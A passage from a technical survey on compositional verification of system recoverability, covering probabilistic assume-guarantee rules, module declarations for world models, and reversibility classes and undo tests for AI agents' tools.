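Nigam and Talcott leave combining such proofs to future work, and their numbers show why this will be difficult. The follower with the ordinary backup recovers if the car in front brakes at no more than 2 m/s². If that car also has a backup controller that recovers by making an emergency stop at 8 m/s², its recovery breaks the assumption in the follower's proof.

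## Modules that recover only with some probability

Many modules are not guaranteed to recover by a fixed deadline, because a repair can fail or a message can get lost. Engineers instead verify that, from every reachable state, the system reaches the recovery set within k steps with probability at least p. To verify this one module at a time, they have to combine the modules' probabilities, and multiplying them can give a badly wrong answer.

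### Why the probability needs a deadline

Without a deadline, the choice of p makes no difference in a finite model. Suppose a system has at least a 1 percent chance of eventual recovery from every reachable state. If it has not recovered after a long wait, it is still in a reachable state and has the same minimum chance of recovery. The probability of missing every such chance shrinks to zero, so the system recovers with probability 1.

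A module that recovers from a crash with probability 0.99 and otherwise stays broken permanently doesn't have the property for any p above 0, because it can reach a broken state from which it never recovers. The 0.99 applies only to recovery from the crash, while the property must hold from every reachable state.

The probability p matters when recovery has a deadline. In the retry-storm models, a full queue eventually drained with probability 1, but recovery could take months. A deadline also makes it easy to calculate the effect of waiting longer. If a system recovers within 10 steps with probability at least 0.9 from every reachable state, it recovers within 30 steps with probability at least 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. The three 10-step attempts need not be independent, because the 0.9 bound applies from whatever state a failed attempt ends in.

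### Combining the modules' probabilities

Suppose two modules each recover by the deadline with probability 0.99 and then stay recovered. Each fails with probability 0.01, so the probability that at least one fails ranges from 0.01, if they always fail together, to 0.02, if they never do. Both modules therefore recover with probability between 0.98 and 0.99. If the modules are independent, the probability is 0.99² = 0.9801.

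In general, if module i fails with probability fᵢ, then

max(0, 1 − f₁ − … − fₙ) ≤ P(all recover) ≤ 1 − (the largest fᵢ).

These are called the Fréchet bounds, and the individual probabilities alone do not allow tighter ones. For modules that each recover with probability 0.99, they give:

| Modules | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.9801 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
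| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |

Competition for a resource can produce the 0 in the last row. Suppose a repair crew has time to visit only 99 of 100 broken modules before the deadline and skips one at random. Each module recovers with probability 0.99, but the probability that all 100 recover is 0.

All the modules are more likely to recover if their failures share a cause than if they fail independently at the same rate. If only a power cut that stops every module can prevent recovery, and it happens with probability 0.01, then all 100 modules recover with probability 0.99. If each module instead failed independently with probability 0.01, they would all recover with probability of about 0.37. But a shared cause is harmful where one working module is enough, as with backups. Two backups that each fail independently with probability 0.01 both fail with probability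 0.0001. If they depend on the same power supply, and it fails with probability 0.01, they both fail with probability 0.01.

If the teams know the shared cause, they can include it in the model and treat only the remaining failures as independent. Suppose the power cut has probability 0.005 and, without it, each module fails independently with probability 0.005. Each module still recovers with probability about 0.99, and all 100 recover with probability 0.995 × 0.995¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.60.

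### Assume-guarantee rules with probabilities

The Fréchet bounds ignore how modules affect one another, but assume-guarantee rules can take this into account. These rules apply to probabilistic automata, which are like the modules described so far except that a move can lead to any of several states, each with a given probability. A strategy chooses the next move, possibly at random or based on the history. When two modules take part in a shared event, their random outcomes are independent, but their recoveries can still be dependent because a strategy can use one module's outcome to choose the other's next move.

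In *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues developed the rules that later work extends. The assumption A and the guarantee G are now bounds on probabilities. The triple A → G holds for a module if every strategy that satisfies A also satisfies G. If M1 satisfies A under every strategy, and A → G holds for M2, then M1 ‖ M2 satisfies G.

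*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) gives an example with a sender, a channel and a receiver. The sender's messages collide with probability below 0.1, and given that, the channel broadcasts a message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel meets that bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. Multiplying the three numbers would be a mistake, because the receiver's 0.7 already allows for the channel's failures.

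### One strategy for both bounds

In a triple, the assumption and the guarantee apply to the same strategy. Suppose a failed machine waits for a mechanic, who repairs it with probability 0.9. The machine's model does not include the reasons a mechanic might stay away, so the strategy decides whether *arrive* happens. Let A require that the mechanic arrives with probability at least 0.8, and let G require that the machine recovers with probability at least 0.72. If the mechanic arrives with probability x, the machine recovers with probability 0.9x, so every strategy that satisfies A also satisfies G.

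A test that considered the strategies separately for A and for G would check that if A holds under all strategies, G does too. This test would be worthless because the mechanic never arrives under some strategies. A therefore does not hold under all of them, and the test would accept any G.

The rule is sound because every strategy of the whole system has a counterpart in each module. The counterpart chooses each move with the probability that the move comes next in the whole system, given what the module has done so far. The module's events then have the same probabilities as in the whole system. For any strategy of M1 ‖ M2, the counterpart in M1 satisfies A by the first premise, so the whole system satisfies A under that strategy. The counterpart in M2 then satisfies A and, by the triple, G, so the whole system also satisfies G.

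A tool checks a triple by searching for a single strategy that satisfies A and violates G, a method called multi-objective model checking. For the machine, it would look for a strategy with an arrival probability of at least 0.8 and a recovery probability below 0.72, and find none. Linear programming can solve such problems, but Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that it is impractical for properties with a time limit. Value iteration, which improves an estimate for each state step by step, can handle such properties.

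Komuravelli and colleagues find assumptions automatically, using simulation between automata instead of probability bounds. Their algorithm starts with a coarse abstraction of M2 and refines it whenever the check with M1 produces a counterexample. It needs at most as many rounds as M2 has states.

### Which recovery properties the rules can prove

The bounds in these rules apply to runs from the initial state, so a system that enters a state it cannot recover from with probability 0.01 can still satisfy a recovery bound of 0.99. To prove a bound for every reachable state, engineers can check the premises again with each module started in each of its own reachable states. For two modules with 1,000 states each, they would check 2,000 starting states instead of up to a million pairs. Some of those pairs may never occur in the whole system, so the check can fail even when the system meets the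 bound.

The basic rule covers only safety properties because one module may wait forever while the others continue. That module's counterpart strategy then stops, which cannot violate a safety property but can prevent recovery. Recovery by a deadline is a safety property, so the rule covers it, but engineers have to check separately that time can always pass, as with recovery contracts.

For eventual recovery, one version of the rule considers only fair strategies, under which chosen groups of events happen infinitely often with probability 1. In the circular wait, a strategy that might lead P and Q into the deadlock is unfair, because their events would stop there, so a proof that covers only fair strategies doesn't rule out the deadlock.

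Another rule is circular: M1 and M2 rely on each other. It requires M2 to satisfy M1's assumption unconditionally, so it can't prove that services X and Y will restart if each needs the other to be running first. All these rules cover every strategy, so they can show that a recovery procedure works but not that some strategy leads to recovery.

### Unknown probabilities

Teams often do not know a failure rate exactly. Mertens and colleagues allow the probabilities in a model to depend on unknown parameters, such as the rate at which a channel loses messages. A triple must then hold for every strategy and every parameter value in a given region, with the same values in the assumption and the guarantee. If the premises hold in different regions, the conclusion holds where the regions overlap. Checking modules separately helps because deciding whether any parameter values satisfy a bound is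 already NP-hard or worse for a single model.

The method can also show that the probability of recovery falls as a parameter rises. If it falls for each module under every strategy, it falls for the whole model, provided that no parameter value in the region reduces a move's probability to zero. Engineers then only have to check the highest value in the region.

Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, give an example in which the rule proves a safety bound only for values of one parameter up to 0.1, although the whole system satisfies the bound up to 1/9, whatever the value of the other parameter.

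The 2026 paper also covers probabilities that can vary within a range during a run. The basic rule remains sound if the permitted distributions form a convex set (any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted) and the choice of distribution may depend on the whole history. The proof covers safety, and therefore recovery by a deadline, but the paper leaves the fair version to future work.

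The condition about history matters because a module can be more likely to fail in the whole system than it is alone. Suppose a module makes the same random choice twice and fails if it goes left the first time and right the second. The probability q of going left lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If q is the same both times, the module fails with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. In the whole system, another module may change state between the two choices. If the rule sets one probability for each state of the whole system, q can then be 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second, which raises the failure probability to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An engineer who believes a rate is unknown but constant should therefore model it as a parameter.

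A common shortcut for composing modules with probability ranges is also unsafe, because it calculates a separate range for each combined outcome and loses the dependence between outcomes. In one example, a module avoids a certain event with probability at least 0.1, but the shortcut allows this probability to fall to 0.05 in the composition.

### Modules with several exits

Recovery procedures often run in stages, with only one module active at a time. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) study such systems in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*. Each module is a Markov decision process, a model with both choices and random outcomes. The modules form a "string diagram", in which an exit of one leads to an entrance of another.

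A module with two exits can't report a single best strategy without knowing what comes after them. Suppose a repair module either repairs the system or hands it over to a backup, and sometimes damages it beyond recovery. It can proceed in three ways. If the backup recovers the system with probability v, the overall probability of recovery is the probability of "repaired" plus v times the probability of "handed over":

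| Method | Repaired | Handed over | Lost | Overall if v = 0.5 | If v = 0.7 | If v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | **0.96** |
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.875 | **0.905** | 0.935 |
| Bold | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each method is best for one of the three backups. Reporting the highest probability for each exit would not help either, because these probabilities, 0.90 and 0.40, add up to 1.3, so no strategy can achieve both.

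The module instead passes on a trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, which contains the pairs of exit probabilities where neither can rise without the other falling. All three methods lie on this curve, and choosing between them at random gives the points in between. If another team replaces the backup, the repair team doesn't have to repeat its analysis, because the new v only changes which point on the curve to use.

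Computing the complete curve is intractable in general, so Watanabe and colleagues compute a sound approximation. They describe the algorithm as highly efficient and use a prototype built on the model checker Storm to show that it scales.

If the goal is to return to the recovery set infinitely often with probability 1, a tool can summarize each module with sets of exits instead of curves. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) determines, for each entrance and each set of permitted exits, what a strategy can reach without risking a forbidden exit or getting stuck away from its goal. A tool can compute this in polynomial time and reuse the result for every copy of the module. Permitting more exits never makes the result worse, so the tool can often infer a result from two earlier ones.

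Both methods work only when one module finishes before the next begins. They can handle a repair followed by a backup, for example, but not a pump and a crew that operate at the same time.

### Three layers around a language-model agent

Probabilities are also the natural choice for AI agents built on language models, because the same instruction can produce different plans. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of contracts around such an agent. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home:

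- The user layer checks the plan against instructions and policies before the robot observes anything. It rejects a visit during rest hours, for example.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls movement as it happens, for instance by stopping the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

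Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F are the events that the three guarantees hold, the chain rule of probability gives

P(all hold) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O).

As an illustration, if the first module recovers with probability 0.95, the second with probability 0.94 given that the first does, and the third with probability 0.96 given that both do, then all three recover with probability 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. This calculation doesn't assume the modules are independent. Without the conditional probabilities, the paper's individual values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 guarantee only that all three recover with probability at least 0.77, the Fréchet lower bound.

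The chain rule holds for any three events, so it provides no assurance until someone estimates its factors. The paper's estimates are inconsistent. It assumes that the user and operational layers fail together with probability 0.02, but its other values imply 0.043. As a result, a second exact formula, which uses the probabilities that layers fail together, gives a different result for the same robot, 0.826. The paper also presents 0.830 as a lower bound, although this formula gives less. That figure is an upper bound because it leaves out the chance that all three layers fail at once.

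Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the information for the three checks becomes available at different times. But they count a single component that performs the checks in sequence as three hidden layers, so the argument supports separate checks more than any particular design. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the factors reliably, because each step of an agent depends on earlier ones, several layers may use the same language model, and replacing that model invalidates the old estimates.

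Even with independent runs, a team needs 299 relevant runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that one factor is at least 0.99. If it does this for all three factors, it can conclude that their product is at least 0.97, but the confidence can drop to 85 percent because each estimate has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

The guarantees also cover safety, not recovery, so a layer that blocked every action could satisfy them. A team could apply the chain rule to recovery by multiplying the probabilities that a monitor notices a fault, that the system then accepts the order to recover, and that it then recovers in time. Estimating each probability requires runs in which a fault has occurred. If faults occur in one run in a thousand, collecting 299 such runs would take about 299,000 runs of normal operation, so the team would have to cause faults deliberately.

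## What each module of a world model has to expose

Every method so far works from a description of each module, such as a list of moves, an interface, a contract or a set of probabilities. Most of the failures happened because a description left out a fact that another team needed. Working back from these failures gives a list of what each module should expose. Current world models for AI systems supply only some of the items on that list.

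### Eight items and the failures behind them

| What the module exposes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every event and variable it shares | A load balancer keeps sending work to an overheated machine, because no model contains the temperature |
| The resources it holds, the most it needs and when it releases them | Two jobs draw on a pool until neither can finish |
| The moves it may make and the moves it must be able to make | A depot accepts calls but never repairs anything |
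| The joint condition for being recovered | Two heaters are each off after every other press, but never together |
| A recovery procedure with its time, cost and needs | Two services each wait for the other to restart |
| How strongly it reacts to other modules | Two rooms that each settle alone push each other away from their target temperatures |
| Which random failures it shares with others | Two backups fail together because they use the same power supply |
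| How far its own description may be wrong | A proof covers a module that does not behave as described |

A team can write most of these items alone, but the teams have to agree on the joint condition because it concerns the whole system. For shared failures, each team only has to name the power supply it uses. No team knows everything that depends on that supply, but a tool can match the names, just as it matches shared events.

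A recovery procedure's requirements have to be recorded as a set, to show that all of them are needed together. If restoring a database takes both a backup and a password, either would appear to be enough in a graph with one arrow from each. Spera's model of agent capabilities preserves such joint requirements. With it, a tool can also compute in polynomial time which capabilities an agent can safely acquire and which forbidden ones are a single step away.

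Small errors in the modules' descriptions can add up to a large error in the computed probability of recovery. Suppose that, in every state, each module's description gives any set of next states a probability that is wrong by at most ε. If n such modules make their random choices independently in each step, the computed probability of recovering within k steps may be wrong by up to n·k·ε. With 20 modules, 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.2, so if the computed probability is 0.99, the true probability could be as low as 0.79.

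Recoverability without a deadline has no margin for small changes in probability. A one-in-a-million chance of entering a dead end hardly changes the probabilities of a single step, but it makes the system unrecoverable. A team therefore has to include any such move, however rare, in its list of may moves.

### A declaration for job A

In the pool of 10 units, job A needs 8 units to finish and job B needs 7. Under the token contract, A may hold more than 3 units only while it has the token, and B more than 2. A complete declaration for A could look like this, with invented figures for the failures:

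| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Shared events and variables | *Draw*, *draw with token* and *finish*, shared with the pool. *Recover* and *resume*, shared with all modules. No shared variables. |
| Resources | Holds 0 to 8 units and never needs more than 8. Takes the token with the fourth unit. Returns all units and the token on finishing, and nothing earlier. |
| May moves | *Draw* with 0 to 2 or 4 to 7 units, *draw with token* with 3, *finish* with 8. *Recover* and *resume* at any time. After *recover*, no draw from 0 units. |
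| Must moves | All of the above except the draw from 0 units, which A may decline. |
| Recovered | A holds no units and stays idle until *resume*. The whole has recovered when both jobs hold nothing at the same moment. |
| Recovery procedure | With no units, stay idle. Otherwise draw up to 8, finish and stay idle. Takes at most 8 moves of A's own and up to 7 more units meanwhile. Needs the pool to hand over free units on request, and B to keep to its limit and to finish if it has the token. |
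| Reaction to others | At most one request per second, however slowly the pool answers. |
| Random failures | Each move fails with probability at most 0.001, and A then repeats it. A runs on the same machine as B, so their failures may coincide. |
| Error | The failure probability may be up to 0.0002 higher than stated. The need for 8 units is an upper limit. |

Both jobs together need at most 15 moves to return everything. If B's declared failure figures are the same, the probability that at least one of these moves fails is at most 15 × 0.0012 = 0.018, even if the failures are dependent. Both jobs therefore recover within 15 moves, without repeating any, with probability at least 0.982.

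Some mistakes in a declaration are safe in only one direction. If A declares 9 units but needs 8, the contract lowers B's limit from 2 to 1, which forbids a few harmless states. If A declares 8 but needs 9, B may hold 2 units while A holds the other 8, and neither can ever finish. Teams should therefore round their needs up. Similarly, they should list a doubtful move as a may move but not as a must move.

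### The modelling languages of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is developing a language that could express such declarations. The programme began in mid-2024 and has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) in an interview that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so broadening the modelling tools made more sense than funding specialised AI systems to use them. Under Ammann's thesis of May 2026, £18 million was moved accordingly, and the programme closes at the end of 2027.

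The planned language would be a common foundation for existing modelling languages, such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets. Ammann wants it to include operators for composing models and a library of results about which properties are preserved when models are composed. For recoverability, those results would have to specify what the modules expose, because modules that recover alone do not always recover when composed.

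The group working on this foundation has shrunk. The mathematician John Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* that all but a few teams had left the main project. Those remaining were working on software for programming with category theory, a general theory of building systems from smaller parts, and example applications. They planned to write a 300-page account by September 2026. ARIA still lists work on this theory, Petri nets and "event structures as world models" as active.

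The programme is also investing in an extended kind of Petri net, which *SDCPNs* (ARIA SgAI Notebook, 2026) introduces. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. The pool needs one place for free units, one for A's units and one for B's, and it starts with 10 tokens in the place for free units. When A draws a unit, one token moves from the free units to A's. When A finishes, 8 tokens move back.

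This model already exposes two items on the list. The shared place shows that A and B affect each other, and the 8 tokens that A needs to finish show its maximum need. The extended nets also attach data to tokens, let transitions depend on that data, and add random delays and continuous change, so they can describe failure rates and much of how modules react to one another. Manifund's funding proposal *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* describes these nets as compositional and includes a plan for a probabilistic model checker. A modeller still has to specify which combinations of tokens count as recovered.

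### Reachability in open Petri nets

Category theory, the branch of mathematics behind this work, gives precise rules for joining models, but it does not make reachability easy to calculate from the parts. Jade (2024) starts by asking whether a state machine that begins in a set I can ever leave a safe set P. The reachable states are the smallest set that contains I and every state that can be reached in one move from a member of the set. The machine is safe if this set lies inside P.

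Baez and Jade Master studied how to combine what each part of a system can reach. They used open Petri nets, in which some places are inputs and others are outputs. Joining two nets merges the outputs of one with the inputs of the other. A table for each net lists the output tokens it can reach from given input tokens. Chaining the two tables gives only results that the joined net can reach, but it can miss some of them.

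Suppose an owner sends a broken part to a workshop. The workshop repairs it, the owner inspects it, and the workshop then delivers it to a store:

| Net | Moves |
|---|---|
| Owner | *send*, from broken to sent; *inspect*, from repaired to approved |
| Workshop | *repair*, from sent to repaired; *deliver*, from approved to stored |

The nets share the places "sent", "repaired" and "approved". Alone, the owner's net can take the part from "broken" only as far as "sent", and the workshop's net cannot take a sent part to "stored" because the part must be inspected first. Chaining the tables allows only one crossing, from the owner to the workshop, so it wrongly suggests that a broken part can never reach the store. The two nets together get it there in four moves by passing it back and forth.

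Missing a reachable state, which may be a dead end, is more dangerous than missing a way back, which causes at most a false alarm. If the workshop could also lose an approved part, the chained tables would not show it. They could therefore help with the search backward from the recovery set but not with the search for reachable states. Baez and Master also describe each net by all the processes it can carry out. These descriptions combine exactly, but they keep the detail that a modular check is supposed to avoid.

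### World models written as programs

Language models can now write world models as programs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes that they write them in the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The language model writes a program from a few observations, a verifier checks it for errors, and the language model revises it. PRISM programs consist of modules that share named actions and can read one another's variables, so a tool can extract the first item on the list from the code. It can also extract the moves. But the code is a hypothesis about the environment, so a move in the program may be missing from the real module.

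PoE-World (Piriyakulkij, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) builds a world model from many small programs called experts. Each expert captures one rule about what happens next, such as how a ball bounces. The system raises each expert's probabilities to a learned power, multiplies them and rescales the result. The experts all help to predict the same next state, so they are not modules with states of their own. But multiplication can remove moves, as synchronous composition does. If one expert gives an outcome probability zero, the others cannot restore it, so adding an expert may remove the only way to recover.

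Many neural networks produce probabilities with softmax, a function that never outputs exactly zero. If a finite world model predicts its next state this way, every state has a path to every other, so the model passes the recoverability check whatever it has learned. The check becomes useful only if it requires recovery by a deadline and with a minimum probability. Dropping very unlikely moves would also change the result, but it might remove a real route into a dead end.

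### Learned latent models

Most learned world models have no named modules or variables from which to read a declaration. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five overlapping families of world models and the safety-relevant information each may omit. Latent state-space models, such as Dreamer, compress observations into a list of numbers, which may fail to distinguish safe situations from hazardous ones. Video-generating models can produce realistic video that gets causes and physics wrong. Spatial models represent objects and distances but can miss rare or hidden objects.

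Task-oriented models are particularly likely to lose information about recovery. MuZero, for instance, predicts rewards, position values and promising moves without reconstructing what it observes. A model trained this way doesn't have to distinguish two situations that earn the same reward. A delivery robot may do equally well for hours whether or not its charger works, but it can recover from a flat battery only if the charger works.

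In the fifth family, prediction and control share a network or training data, so both can be wrong at once. A declaration should list what they share as a common source of failure. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, also finds that operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside the model. Someone then has to supply them separately and keep them consistent with the model.

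A learned model can come with a bound on its own error, at least in principle. *Foundation World Models* cites methods that measure how much an abstraction differs from the environment, but notes that current estimates often assume fixed data or full exploration. In its example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contains none of the forklifts that use it. The paper proposes updating the error bound as the robot collects data and treating such a route as uncertified until then.

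### Why must moves are hard to learn

If a team has seen a service restart, *restart* is one of the service's may moves. A must move has to be available in every situation that the description treats as the same state. Seeing the service restart doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the service could restart in that particular context.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 attempts to restart a service, all successful, and the description has one state called "down". The service needs a password store to restart, but the log doesn't show this because the store was running every time. If the attempts were independent, the log supports a success rate of at least 99.7 percent under similar conditions, with 95 percent confidence. But after a power cut the store may be down too, and then every attempt fails.

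Experiments can reveal such dependencies by switching off possible prerequisites. With 20 candidates, testing each one takes 20 experiments. But if the service can use either of two password stores, it fails only when both are off. Finding that dependency requires testing pairs, and 20 candidates form 190 pairs. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to test. A reliable "must move" therefore usually has to come from the module's design, as a guarantee with stated conditions. Tests can then look for counterexamples.

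### Reversibility classes for agents' tools

AI agents' tools are a practical test of such promises, because tool developers already publish machine-readable descriptions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or able to affect the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes that describe recovery directly:

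| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back itself, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
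| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect, as when a secret gets out | Never act autonomously |

Tools with neither a label nor trusted MCP marks count as R4. A developer can assign different classes to different arguments of the same tool, and an agent can sometimes turn a riskier call into R1 by saving the state beforehand.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers and could also translate the MCP marks into the five classes for 481 of them. The labels and marks agreed on 363 tools and differed on 118. The marks gave a stricter class in 85 cases and a more lenient one in 33. The marks have no equivalent of R2, so they differed from the labels on all 13 comparable tools in that class. If agents had to ask for approval from R2 upward, using the marks instead of the labels would change the decision for 61 tools. For 20 of these, the marks would let the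 agent proceed where the labels require approval.

The differences do not show which description is right, because the labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, Sufi's ratings matched the drafts in 75 cases and were stricter in 67. Some disagreements were about a tool's surroundings, such as whether outsiders might have seen a change or who could reverse it, which cannot be determined from the tool's own description.

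### When undoing erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo actions work. In one set of trials, an agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the agent's edit then had to be undone. They compared restoring a saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the two later versions. The results were the same for all four test files:

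| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Also erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Also erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

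Databases and version control had similar problems. An agent created a database table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the row. In Git, a contributor saved new work after the agent saved its own. Stepping back one version then removed the contributor's version from the branch and left the agent's in place.

A check that only compares the result with the starting state would pass both the restored file and the deleted table. The failure resembles that of the two heaters, because returning the agent's work to its starting state moves the colleague's work away from its correct state. The joint condition has to require that the agent's edit is gone and all later work is still there. Both declarations also have to list the file or table as shared.

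In other trials, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text field in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. When the text was in a rich text editor, none of the three browsers restored it. The undo action "reopen the tab" is therefore a must move only for certain combinations of browser, editor and stored data.

### Recovery paths with scores and budgets

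*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives a recovery path before the agent acts, instead of assigning a class. A person first records whether each tool's effect can be reversed exactly, under some condition, with a loss, or not at all. POLAR then searches for a sequence of reversing actions and scores it by its weakest step. It blocks the original action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

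The path is a hypothesis, because POLAR does not simulate the state after the action, and its author may have misjudged a tool. The score is not a probability. A path of ten steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9, but if each step had an independent 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed would be about 0.35.

In tests with six language models in three customer-service domains, POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the model with the best initial result fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The reward does not directly measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

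*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies the cost of reversing an action. An action has a weak budget of k if every possible outcome has some way back that costs at most k. It has a strong budget of k if some policy returns at a cost of at most k whatever happens along the way.

In their example, a shopping agent places an order from a cart. If the item has already shipped, returning it costs 10, and searching for it again and putting it back in the cart cost 1 each, so the weak budget is 12. No strong budget exists, because the item may become unavailable whenever the agent tries to put it back, and the agent may have to search any number of times. The agent still returns to the original state eventually if an attempt that can succeed does not fail forever. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1.

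Canonaco and colleagues applied the method to 1,871 actions from 20 planning domains. They found a weak budget for 900 of them. Of these, 383 also had a strong budget, while 506 had a policy that eventually succeeds but has no cost limit. Another 158 actions were irreversible, and the tests could not classify the remaining 813.

The paper also shows how to combine reversal policies for different parts of a model. If two policies do not interfere with each other and never act in the same state, their combined worst-case cost is the larger of their two worst-case costs. This result does not cover two modules that recover at the same time and compete for a resource, because both policies belong to a single model in which one agent acts.

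### An agent's beliefs and its effects on the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides the state involved in undoing an agent's work into the agent's beliefs and its effects on the world. A system can always roll back the beliefs by deleting the later part of the agent's context, but it can undo the effects only in part. The paper sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for, and those that are irreversible.

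Their algorithm handles changes a user makes to the instructions while the agent is working. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, rolls back to just before it, and makes a new plan. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as a complete restart, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

The classes do not account for other people's later changes. Zhai and colleagues list creating a file as exactly reversible, because the agent can delete it. If someone else has since added to the file, deleting it erases their work, just as deleting the database table erased the new row. Rolling back beliefs is also risky, because an agent that loses the part of its context in which it sent an email may send the email again. A record of the agent's effects therefore has to survive the rollback.

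A system that runs agents also has to decide which saved state to resume from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses "recoverability" to mean the ability to make this decision, rather than the existence of a way back. Suppose an agent saves an approved document and later saves an edit that fails a required check. If a tool call then fails, restoring the newest version would bring back the rejected edit. The system should return to the approved version if the approval still applies.

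Even a good saved state may not justify continuing. For example, a failed call may already have sent a payment, so repeating it could send a second one. Zhang and Liu therefore require the system either to approve a saved state together with a next action or to withhold permission to continue. The system must then carry out that decision, keep the evidence for it and limit repeated attempts. They also require tests in which stopping is the wrong decision, because a system that always stopped would otherwise pass.

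In trials with files, an agent could restore a forbidden version accurately and still repair it into a correct final document, so checking the restoration or the final result would not have revealed the mistake. A module's declaration should therefore state both what a recovery procedure does and when the module may start it.

### What these declarations leave out

Together, the declarations for agents' tools cover recovery procedures better than anything else on the list:

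| Item | What the declarations contain |
|---|---|
| Shared events and variables | Kang and colleagues record which data a tool changes, and Canonaco and colleagues use a full list of variables, but neither marks what other modules share |
| Resources | POLAR marks tools that use something up, without a maximum need or conditions of release |
| May and must moves | Canonaco and colleagues list every outcome of an action; Waghmare and Sufi classify only calls that succeed as requested |
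| Joint condition for recovery | Missing |
| Recovery procedure | Reversing actions, often with costs or conditions, but rarely a time limit |
| Reaction to others | Missing |
| Shared random failures | Missing |
| Bound on error | Missing, although POLAR records how confident the author is in each entry |

These gaps matter for job A's fourth draw, which is harmless if B holds 2 units but leads to a state with no return if B holds 3. The call and its arguments are identical in both cases, so a class based only on them must be the same for both draws. POLAR could distinguish the draws with a condition on the current state, but only if whoever wrote that condition for A's tool knew how many units B needs.

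## Judging a pass or a failure

A recoverability check can mislead whether it passes or fails. It may fail because an interface describes a module too coarsely, or pass because the model leaves out whatever prevents recovery. Before acting on a result, an engineer should find out what it depends on.

### What proves that recovery is impossible

One run that ends in a forbidden state is enough to show that a system violates a safety property. No single run can show that recovery is impossible, because the system might have recovered by another route. Malik and Ware, in *On the Computation of Counterexamples in Compositional Nonblocking Verification*, therefore define a counterexample as a path to a state from which no sequence of events leads to recovery. An engineer can check the path by replaying it, but showing that recovery is impossible from its last state requires a separate proof.

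A set of states proves that the last state of the path cannot lead to a recovered state if the set contains that last state, contains no recovered state, and has no moves leading out of it. Anyone can check these three conditions without repeating the search that found the set.

In the pool of 10 units, where job A needs 8 units and job B needs 7, seven draws lead to the state (4, 3), in which A holds 4 units and B holds 3. The set of states with no return contains the ten states in which A holds at least 4 units and B at least 3. Without that set, the seven draws would look like normal operation.

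### Carrying a counterexample back to the original modules

When a tool merges and shrinks modules, the path it finds runs through merged states and contains silent moves instead of named events. Malik and Ware translate the path back by undoing the tool's steps, starting with the last:

- To undo a composition, they regroup the states of the individual modules.
- To undo hiding, they look up which event each silent move replaced.
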